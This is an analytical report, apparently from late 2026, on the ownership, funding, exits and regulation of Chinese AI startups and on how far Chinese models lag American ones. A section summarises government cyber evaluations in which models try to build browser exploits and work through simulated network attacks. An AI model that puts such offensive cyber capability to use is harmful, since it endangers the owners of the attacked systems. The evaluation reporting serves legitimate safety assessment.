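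Manus announced on 11 August that it was leaving Meta. It told users that it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and that some of them might lose their data. Three days later, 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) cited a Nikkei Asia report that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund would buy shares in Manus from Meta for a combined price of roughly what Meta had paid, and that Tencent would become the largest shareholder.

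The October announcement lists Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as existing investors, so the purchase appears to have gone through. Nobody has published the size of their stakes. The new round added at most about 12.5% in new shares, split among at least five investors, so Tencent is probably still the largest shareholder. It is unclear whether Tencent can outvote the founders and the other investors.

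Tencent and its partners seem to have got a good price. Meta had paid about 20 times Manus's annualized revenue. By June 2026 that revenue had grown to between $400 million and $500 million, according to a Chinese business newspaper cited by 凤凰网, so the Chinese investors paid only four or five times revenue. Part of the growth came from Meta's advertising system, which Manus has since lost. Even so, the valuation reported in October implies that the investors doubled their money on paper in about two months (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). Meta apparently got back only its purchase price.

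Tencent gained a large stake in Manus, a leading agent company, without having to outbid an American rival. There is no evidence that Tencent asked for the order, but a ban on foreign buyers helps domestic bidders. Manus may not stay private for long, as Begeek's *L’échec avec Meta n’a pas freiné les ambitions de Manus* (2026) says it is considering a Hong Kong listing.

### Which exits are open in December 2026

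A listing is the best exit for a strong Chinese model startup, and the only one that has worked on a large scale. It now seems to require a mainland parent company and the approval of several government bodies, any of which can delay it. It also depends on investor sentiment. A startup worth less than about $1 billion with little revenue can't use Hong Kong's listing rules for technology companies, which probably excludes the weakest companies, whose investors most need to sell.

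A domestic internet company could legally buy a model startup, but the best ones have become too expensive. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is more than twice the free cash flow that Alibaba generated in the year it first invested in the startup. Regulators might also object. An acquisition by a company as large as Alibaba or Tencent generally needs antitrust approval if the startup has at least 800 million yuan in annual Chinese revenue, and regulators can choose to review smaller deals. A struggling startup would be cheaper, but a potential buyer can often hire the researchers it wants without paying for the company.

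A sale to a foreign company is close to impossible for a leading model developer. Beijing reversed the sale of an agent company that had already moved to Singapore, so it is very unlikely to approve one for Moonshot or DeepSeek. The draft export controls of October 2026 also suggest it would refuse. Since January 2025, American law has barred Americans from buying into Chinese companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and K3 was probably above that limit. The rules exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange, so a listing also lets in American investors who couldn't have bought the same shares privately.

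Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot therefore don't have to sell themselves to an internet company to repay their investors. Their early backers can wait for a lock-up to end or, in Moonshot's case, look for a private buyer while the listing is delayed. A smaller startup that can't grow large enough to list has to keep finding private investors, sell to one of a few Chinese companies or face its buyback deadlines.

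## Whether an American-style shakeup could happen in China

American AI startups have gone through three kinds of upheaval since 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and nearly lost the entire staff to Microsoft. Large technology companies emptied several weaker startups by hiring their leaders and licensing their technology. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and chips, built models that rival or surpass their backers' own. Each depended on particular conditions, only some of which exist in China.

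### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI that benefits humanity, not to its investors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no shares. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

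On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. Talks about his return failed over the weekend, so Microsoft offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group, and then offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of the about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

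The threat worked because Microsoft could have carried on OpenAI's work almost without a break. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's contract gave it rights to the technology. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so the staff could leave together. They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman.

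A similar crisis would need a board that can dismiss the founder without asking shareholders, and a founder who can't outvote the board. It would also need a backer able to hire all the company's staff, and employees who side with the founder.

### Who could dismiss a Chinese founder

No leading Chinese startup appears to have a board like OpenAI's. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who turn against him. Liang Wenfeng is safe at DeepSeek because he holds most of the votes. Extra votes also protect Yan Junjie at MiniMax, but Zhipu's founders have no extra votes, and Moonshot's voting arrangements are still not public.

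Even a lawful dismissal can be hard to carry out in China. Every company there registers a legal representative, who can sign on its behalf, and has an official seal that makes its documents valid. A board would struggle to remove a founder over a weekend if he had the seal and was the legal representative. In June 2020 the board of Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted 7–1 to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. He had the seal and was still the legal representative, and he kept running the company for almost two years.

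Chinese investors more often put pressure on founders through contracts. In November 2024 investors in Yang Zhilin's previous company, Recurrent AI, took him to arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that he had started Moonshot without the consent he needed from them. They soon withdrew the case, and Yang stayed in charge of Moonshot.

StepFun has changed its leadership without a public fight. In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the machine-vision company Megvii, became chairman and took charge of strategy and technical direction, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). The founder, Jiang Daxin, is still chief executive. It is unclear whether StepFun's investors asked for the change.

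Alibaba comes closest to Microsoft's position. It is a large shareholder in Moonshot and reportedly supplies many of its chips. But Tencent and Meituan are also shareholders, and either could offer jobs to Moonshot's staff. Because Moonshot's weights are open, a new employer could continue developing Moonshot's latest model without a special contract like Microsoft's. Non-compete agreements would make hiring the staff harder, but enforcing them against hundreds of people would be expensive because the old employer has to pay each person every month.

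A Chinese founder who suddenly loses control is more likely to lose it to the state than to his own directors. Chinese officials can act without regard to investors, as OpenAI's board could. After regulators stopped Ant's share sale in 2020, the company restructured, and its founder, Jack Ma, gave up control in January 2023. His share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. The change took over two years and did not set off a mass resignation.

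### How large companies absorbed American startups

In a hire-and-license deal, a large company pays a startup for the right to use its technology and hires its leaders at about the same time. The startup passes much of the money to its investors and staff. It then continues under its old name with its remaining employees, customers and legal liabilities.

| Date | Startup | Large company | Reported payment | Who moved |
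|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection | Microsoft | about $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff |
| June 2024 | Adept | Amazon | about $330 million | Chief executive and about two thirds of staff |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Google | about $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| July 2025 | Windsurf | Google | about $2.4 billion | Chief executive and about 40 staff |

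Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all built their own models and had little prospect of covering their training bills. Windsurf made a coding tool and had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI, but the deal fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, and a few days later another startup, Cognition, bought what was left of the company.

These deals are faster than purchases because a large acquisition in the United States requires an antitrust filing and a waiting period, while hiring people normally requires neither. But in September 2024 Britain's competition authority ruled that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

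Companies still buy startups outright when they want the product and customers as well as the staff. SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, did this with the coding tool Cursor.

### What Chinese merger review covers

China's State Administration for Market Regulation reviews deals in which one company gains control of another or a decisive influence over it. The law covers influence gained by contract, so it could apply to a hire-and-license deal. A minority stake without important vetoes doesn't count as control or decisive influence, which helps explain why the internet companies have bought so many small stakes without waiting for approval.

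A filing is compulsory only if the target's Chinese revenue in the previous year exceeded 800 million yuan. In 2025 Zhipu had total revenue of 724 million yuan, StepFun nearly 500 million, and MiniMax the equivalent of about 560 million, much of it from abroad. So an internet company could have bought any of the three in 2026 without filing, unless the regulator asked it to. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was 954 million yuan, so it will almost certainly be above the limit in 2027.

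Review can take nearly a year. Xinhua (2026) reported that Tencent applied on 11 June 2025 to buy Ximalaya, an online audio platform, and got approval with five conditions on 12 May 2026. Moonshot's valuation rose about eightfold in less time. A model startup short of money might not survive an 11-month wait, and its researchers could find other jobs before the deal closed.

The penalties for skipping review have become much heavier. In November 2026 the regulator fined Baidu 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for completing its purchase of part of the livestreaming company Joyy without approval, according to 钛媒体 (2026). The fine was small because the old version of the law applied and the regulator found no harm to competition. Since August 2022 the maximum has been 5 million yuan for a harmless deal and 10% of the buyer's annual sales for a harmful one, which for Alibaba would be roughly 100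 billion yuan.

Regulators are also investigating how the internet companies treat competitors. In September 2026 they were examining Alibaba and Meituan units over online travel booking, shortly after fining Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan, according to China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026). The companies are still investing in AI. The same article reports that Alibaba planned to lead, and Tencent to join, a $300 million investment in UniPat AI, which makes training data and tests for AI models. At the expected valuation of $2.5 billion, the new investors would together own about 12%.

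### Why Chinese companies haven't copied the American deals

A Chinese internet company has less reason to pay for a licence, because most of the startups have published the weights of their important models. It can also hire researchers one at a time without paying the startup. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI would have been harder to justify if Google could have downloaded the company's models and recruited its founders separately.

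Non-compete agreements could still make such a deal worthwhile. A startup in China can charge for releasing its core staff from these agreements, which a California company usually can't do. Many founders also face deadlines for buying back their investors' shares and would welcome the cash.

A full purchase brings obligations that a hiring deal may avoid. At a forum in Shanghai in November 2026, lawyers and officials discussed registered algorithms, rights to training data, patent ownership and contracts for core staff as obstacles to AI acquisitions, according to China Money Network's *China AI M&A Forum Highlights Compliance as Key* (2026). These are real problems for a buyer, although the law firm that organised the event sells advice on them.

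The closest Chinese equivalent so far is 01.AI's deal with Alibaba. On 2 January 2025, 01.AI announced that it would move most of its pretraining and computing-infrastructure staff to Alibaba, 虎嗅 reports. The two companies set up a joint laboratory, and 01.AI gave up on the largest models. As in the American deals, a large company got a team of specialists and left the rest of the startup in business. But Alibaba was already a shareholder, Kai-Fu Lee stayed at 01.AI, and neither company has disclosed a payment.

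### How OpenAI and Anthropic outgrew their backers

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. It ran the servers for OpenAI's models, sold the models to its cloud customers and built them into its office software. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, and Google invested more than $3 billion. Both also supplied Anthropic with chips and sold its Claude models through their clouds.

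Having several backers made the startups less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic could train on Amazon's chips or Google's, and Google agreed to own no more than 15% of the company, without voting rights or a board seat. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft's cloud but later signed large contracts with Oracle and others. After OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and no longer had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

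The backers kept selling the startups' models even after starting to build their own. A cloud company earns money when its customers use Claude, and those customers might leave if it offered only a weaker model. This gave the startups access to a huge sales force. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and the company has applied to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Both figures are second-hand, from a 金融界 article promoting 01.AI.

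### How close Chinese startups are to doing the same

Moonshot has already matched part of this rise. Its K3 model beat Alibaba's Qwen on important tests. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan all own shares in Moonshot, which makes it harder for any one of them to hold the company back. DeepSeek is worth about $92 billion on paper, and Tencent's shares in it carry no votes, much like Google's in Anthropic.

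The startups can also raise money from many sources besides the internet companies. The table adds up this year's funding rounds and share sales, except for Moonshot's round at a $50 billion valuation, because the amount raised is unknown.

| Startup | Raised in 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about $23 billion, including $3 billion from Liang |
| Moonshot | about $7.4 billion |
| Zhipu | about $4.6 billion |
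| StepFun | about $3 billion |
| MiniMax | about $1.8 billion |

The total is almost $40 billion. OpenAI alone arranged a funding round of that size in early 2025, so the Chinese startups still have far less to spend, but few of them now need a particular internet company's money to survive. They mostly can't turn to American investors. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had told several private companies to refuse American money without explicit approval, according to the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網 (2026).

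Finding customers is a bigger problem for the startups. Zhipu and MiniMax together had revenue of $259 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic had about 63 times as much. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance mainly promote their own models, and when they offer a startup's open model, they often owe the startup nothing. Alibaba plans to pay MiniMax up to $7.5 million this year, a tiny fraction of what American cloud companies pay for Claude.

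Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing K3's revenue could give it a sales force like Anthropic's. But Moonshot would then depend on American companies while American officials are accusing it of breaking export rules.

The backers also can't supply enough chips. Amazon and Google could give Anthropic large numbers of processors they had designed themselves. Alibaba designs chips too, but doesn't have enough for its own needs. A Chinese startup can overtake its backer for a few months with a better model, but to stay ahead it would need computing power that its backer may not have to spare.

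### The shakeout China has already had

Two of the six tigers have stopped training large general models, and the other four have kept going. None has gone bankrupt or sold itself to an internet company.

| Startup | Still trains large general models | Main business | Access to the stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Model access for developers | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | Yes | Model access and consumer apps | Listed in Hong Kong |
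| Moonshot | Yes | Model access and subscriptions | Confidential application |
| StepFun | Yes | Models for phones and cars | Listing paused |
| Baichuan | No | Medical AI | Private |
| 01.AI | No | AI projects for large organisations | Aims to list in 2027 |

#### 01.AI

Lee told 虎嗅 in June 2026 that foundation models were "a war of resources" that was bound to end in concentration. After asking himself how much money 01.AI would need to come first and how likely it was to succeed, he decided to leave. At the worst point, a third of the desks in 01.AI's office were empty.

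01.AI now models itself on Palantir, the American company that builds data systems for governments and large businesses. Lee visits chief executives himself to win contracts. One project is a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on chicken farms. 01.AI took orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million. By May 2026 its orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan, and it hoped to break even this year.

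An order becomes revenue only when 01.AI does the work. 虎嗅 argues that the company still has the problems of AI 1.0. Its projects need a lot of tailoring, and many customers seem to be buying because of Lee's reputation. Even so, the plan is more promising than training a model that few people would have used. 每日经济新闻 (2026) reported that in October the city of Hangzhou and one of its districts invested several hundred million yuan in 01.AI, which agreed to move its headquarters there.

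#### Baichuan

Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024 from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, at a valuation of 20 billion yuan. Less than eight months later, according to DoNews, it stopped training new general models and gave up its business of serving other companies. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, wanted to concentrate on medicine, which had interested him since before he founded the company.

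Almost all of Wang's co-founders opposed the change, 凤凰网 reports. They thought it meant giving up a large market and would make it harder to go public. Wang got his way and kept the company, but they left one after another, and the last of them, Ru Liyun, had gone by July 2026. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff forced the board to reverse its decision by threatening to leave.

Baichuan now offers a family-doctor app called Baixiaoyi and a medical model, Baichuan-M4. It hopes to earn money from patients, hospitals and drug companies, but it hasn't shown that they will pay enough. Although it has left general models, Baichuan still competes with its investors. Alibaba's affiliate Ant is heavily promoting its own health assistant, and Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan all run online medical services.

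#### StepFun

StepFun looked like the next success until this month. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and nearly $2.5 billion in May, and converted itself into a mainland joint-stock company to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Investors had suggested a valuation of up to $12 billion, about 68 times the 1.2 billion yuan of revenue it expected for the year. Tencent invested for the third time, and a Hong Kong government fund joined the May round.

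StepFun's main customers are device makers. The company says its models run on more than 42 million phones and other devices, according to DoNews. A phone maker that has built a model into its software can't replace it as easily as a programmer can switch to a cheaper supplier. In October StepFun began selling its own phone for 3,999 yuan, so it now competes with some of these customers, including ZTE, which is also an investor in StepFun.

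On 4 December Reuters reported that StepFun had paused its listing after the fall of Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining. According to 鉅亨網's summary of the report, regulators are widening a review of technology investments that Chen supported. StepFun is based in Shanghai, and one of its shareholders is a city-owned investment company. The report doesn't accuse StepFun of wrongdoing. The company has plenty of cash, but a long delay could be expensive if its investors have the usual right to make it buy back their shares.

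### What Kai-Fu Lee predicted

In late 2023 Lee told The Information that Chinese AI startups were in a "qualifying round". They first had to prove that they could build a good model. Those that succeeded would then have to increase revenue and eventually make a profit.

Lee was right about the order of events. By 2025 most developers had dropped out of serious competition, and by 2026 investors were asking the survivors about revenue. But his own company, which had just reached a $1 billion valuation at the time of the interview, left the race about a year later. No company has finished the second phase, since Zhipu and MiniMax both still lose money.

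Lee's narrower forecast in March 2025, that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance might be left, has held up less well. He also said then that investors were increasingly reluctant to back expensive model companies, according to *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The article quotes another Chinese investor who called some of the startups "unipigs", meaning companies that raise a lot of money and earn little. That reluctance faded quickly, and five startups raised almost $40 billion in 2026. Tencent and Xiaomi also still train their own models, so at least nine sizeable developers remain.

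Other forecasters expected something closer to a single winner. *China's AI* (Chang, 2025) compares the contest to the group-buying war that began around 2010, when more than 5,000 Chinese websites offered discounts to people who bought together. Only a few survived, led by Meituan. The comparison fits the price cuts better than the result. A group-buying site with more shoppers could attract more restaurants, which brought in more shoppers. But a developer who pays for access to a model gains little from other people using it and can switch suppliers in an afternoon. This keeps profits low for everyone, but it also lets a company that has fallen behind recover by releasing a good new model, as Moonshot did in 2026.

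Forecasts about particular companies did better. In July 2025 AI Proem's *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* (2025) suggested that Baichuan might soon stop being a serious contender in language models. By then the company had lost most of its technical leaders.

### Why more startups may drop out

The cost of staying in the race keeps rising. ByteDance plans to spend 160 billion yuan on buildings and equipment in 2026, about eight times as much as StepFun raised this year. StepFun doesn't have to match that, because much of ByteDance's spending serves Doubao's users. But StepFun must train models good enough that phone makers won't switch to ByteDance, and its revenue pays for only a small part of that training.

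A fall in share prices would make it more expensive for startups to raise money. If a startup sells $1 billion of new shares when it is worth $12 billion, it gives up 7.7% of the company. If it is worth $4 billion, it gives up 20%. Employees' stock options would also lose value, making it easier for a competitor to hire away the best researchers.

The share prices of listed model companies are very unstable. Zhipu fell by more than 11% during trading on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026). On the morning of 4 December, Zhipu was up 20% and MiniMax was up 48%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Neither report gives a reason. A company that needs to sell shares in a bad week could get a much worse price than one that sold a month earlier.

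Startups may also soon depend more on their investors' clouds. If the new American rule on remote access cuts startups off from rented chips in Southeast Asia, they will have to find replacements in China, where Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance control much of the supply and need it for their own models.

### Why the remaining startups may survive

The leading startups have enough cash to get through a bad year. Zhipu's July share sale would pay for several years of research at its recent rate of spending, and DeepSeek has raised five times as much as Zhipu this year. Founders who hold most of the votes can also refuse an offer that their investors would like to accept. Alibaba or Tencent could have afforded to buy MiniMax at its July share price, but neither could take control without Yan's agreement.

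A listing gives startups another way to avoid a sale, though it has become less dependable. *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* (Ng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that AI companies had helped Hong Kong overtake New York in money raised from new listings. Mainland exchanges accepted only six listing applications between July and early November, compared with 242 in the first half, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). Applications usually bunch up in June, but the article also links the drop to falling share prices and stricter regulators.

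Local governments can keep a weak company going for years if it brings them jobs and prestige. Hangzhou's investment, for example, gives 01.AI more money for its new business almost two years after the company gave up on the largest models. This support makes a sudden wave of closures less likely, though it can also leave good engineers in companies with little chance of success. Relying on it is also risky because a change in city politics can interrupt a company's fundraising, as the trouble at StepFun shows.

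### How likely each upheaval is

A boardroom crisis like OpenAI's is very unlikely at DeepSeek or MiniMax and improbable at Zhipu. Moonshot is harder to judge, and the assessment could change if its prospectus shows that Yang has few votes or that Alibaba can block the choice of chief executive. A sudden change at the top is more likely to come from Chinese authorities investigating a founder, and the inquiry in Shanghai makes StepFun the company to watch for this.

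Internet companies will probably keep absorbing weaker startups, mostly through hiring and joint laboratories. Of the four tigers that still train large models, StepFun is the most likely to be absorbed. If its listing stays frozen through 2027 and Tencent keeps adding to its stake, a Tencent takeover of its model team would become plausible. Outright purchases would become more attractive if regulators quickly approved an internet company's purchase of a model developer, and less attractive if they imposed a large fine for an unreported hiring deal.

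One Chinese startup has already partly overtaken its backers. Moonshot has built a better model than its largest known corporate shareholder, at least for a time, but it is unlikely to become a business on Anthropic's scale in the next two years without many more chips. A revenue-sharing agreement with a major American cloud company or a large increase in Chinese chip production would improve its chances. Strict enforcement of the American rule or another price war in China would reduce them. DeepSeek has the most money to try, and its first large purchases of computing power will show whether a Chinese startup can use that money to get chips.

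## How far Chinese models are behind the American frontier

In December 2026 the best Chinese model with published weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public American models on general tests. Estimates for cybersecurity range from four to seven months. In the spring, an American government agency put DeepSeek eight months behind. The estimates differ because researchers test different models and skills and count from different dates.

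### How to calculate a lag

A Chinese model's lag is the time between an American model first reaching its score and the Chinese model doing so. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach that level, on 1 September.

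Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1, publishing K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Nobody had released a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, which is the age of the American technology that the best open-weight model now equals. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its own customers waited only 53 days.

| Model | Weights published | Lag at that date |
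|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag has not steadily grown or shrunk. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o from seven months earlier, according to the scores in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. DeepSeek's R1 came out a month later and was only about four months behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI's own index.

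All these figures compare open models with closed ones. They are a rough measure of China's lag because the best open models are Chinese. But they leave out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's main Doubao models. If one of those is better than Kimi, China's real lag is shorter.

The comparison also depends on the test, since Kimi is level with Fable 5.1 on one Artificial Analysis index and slightly ahead on another, which the firm revises as models improve. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the second index in October. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

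A three-month lag is also a bigger gap when the frontier is moving quickly. If Fable 5.1 scored close to 337, the best American score on Raschka's index rose by about 31 points in the following three months. It had risen by at most 14 points in the 12 weeks before that.

### Cybersecurity and the government evaluations

Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared models in October on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. The nearest American scores were 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Counted from October, that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

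Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, when it was only four or five months behind. That is still longer than the 64 days for K3.1 Pro, but part of the difference between "three months" and "six to seven months" comes from how old the Chinese model was when the gap was measured.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result. In July it found that GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks and like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. That put GLM-5.2 four months behind on the narrow tasks and seven months behind on the simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released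 in June.

The American evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. In April it ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro through benchmarks in several fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had just released GPT-5. CAISI's estimate is the longest of the recent ones, but DeepSeek didn't have the best Chinese model for long. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though they were still well below those of the best closed American models.

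CAISI's latest published evaluation of a Chinese model is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British institute from July, updated in August. In the first of its two tests, models tried to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the hardest goal, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

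The second test is a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

Zhipu's tests of GLM-5.3 show a much smaller gap. The model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored below both on the Chrome test. Chinese developers seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

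| Estimate by | Chinese model | What the tests cover | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Cyber tests of the published model may therefore make Moonshot look further behind than it is.

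### What a lag in months leaves out

American developers have models that the public can't use, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before any public release. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October, so a lag measured against it could change by 13 days depending on which date is used. A company's own staff use a new model even earlier. Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Late in K3's development, Moonshot's engineers had an early version do most of the work of speeding up the low-level code that runs on their chips. But Axios reports that some American developers have slowed releases because of security risks while Chinese ones have pressed ahead, which suggests that Chinese developers are further behind in private models than in public ones.

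Public test scores can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer has trained it on similar tasks. American developers do this too, but the scores could understate the gap if Chinese developers do it more. One way to check is to test models on real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as building data tools and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly specified tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

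An older result also suggests a longer gap than most estimates from public benchmarks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* cites a test by METR, a group that measures how long a job AI models can handle. A version of Kimi K2 from November 2025 succeeded half the time on jobs that take a person 58 minutes, about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Kimi has improved a great deal since then.

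Long tasks are hard because small mistakes add up. K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 of 10 for the two most reliable American models. If the steps were equally hard and independent of each other, K3 would have about a 93% chance of completing each one and the American models nearly 99%, a difference that someone using them for short tasks would barely notice.

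Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models. It fits a trend to METR's data and puts them 4.4 months behind closed models on long tasks. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). For open models, that length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would eventually catch up if both trends continue.

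Even if Chinese models matched American ones, American companies could run more copies of them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With seven times the computing power, American companies could run about seven times as many copies of the same model, to serve customers or do their own research. The real ratio is somewhat lower because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

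### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or under 4%, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Like DeepSeek's V3, K3 is a mixture of experts. For each token, a component called a router picks 16 of K3's 896 small networks, or experts. K3 still uses nearly three times as much computation per token as V3.

A model this sparse is hard to train because the router tends to overload a few experts while others sit idle and learn little. The usual remedy is to keep adjusting the router by trial and error during training. Moonshot instead calculates the assignments directly from the distribution of the router's scores, which keeps the load even without a setting that engineers have to tune.

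Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as a form of linear attention. Attention is the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. In its ordinary form, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A linear layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so twice the text takes only about twice the work. The summary can lose details, so K3 mixes these layers with ordinary ones. This helps it handle texts of up to a million tokens with a reasonable amount of computation.

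Attention Residuals let K3's later layers draw selectively on the results of earlier ones. A language model processes text in many layers, and normally each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers receive. By the last layers, an early result is a small part of a large sum. Moonshot groups the layers in blocks to save memory. In its experiments, a model with this design needed 20% less training computation to match a standard one, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

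Together with better data and training methods, these changes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, so Moonshot could have matched K2's quality with about 40% of the computing power. It used the gain to train a much larger model instead. K3's size makes it awkward to run, and the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends using at least 64 linked chips.

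K3 came close to the American frontier when it appeared. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57.1 on the index it used in July, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works through a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3% and Sol 88.8%.

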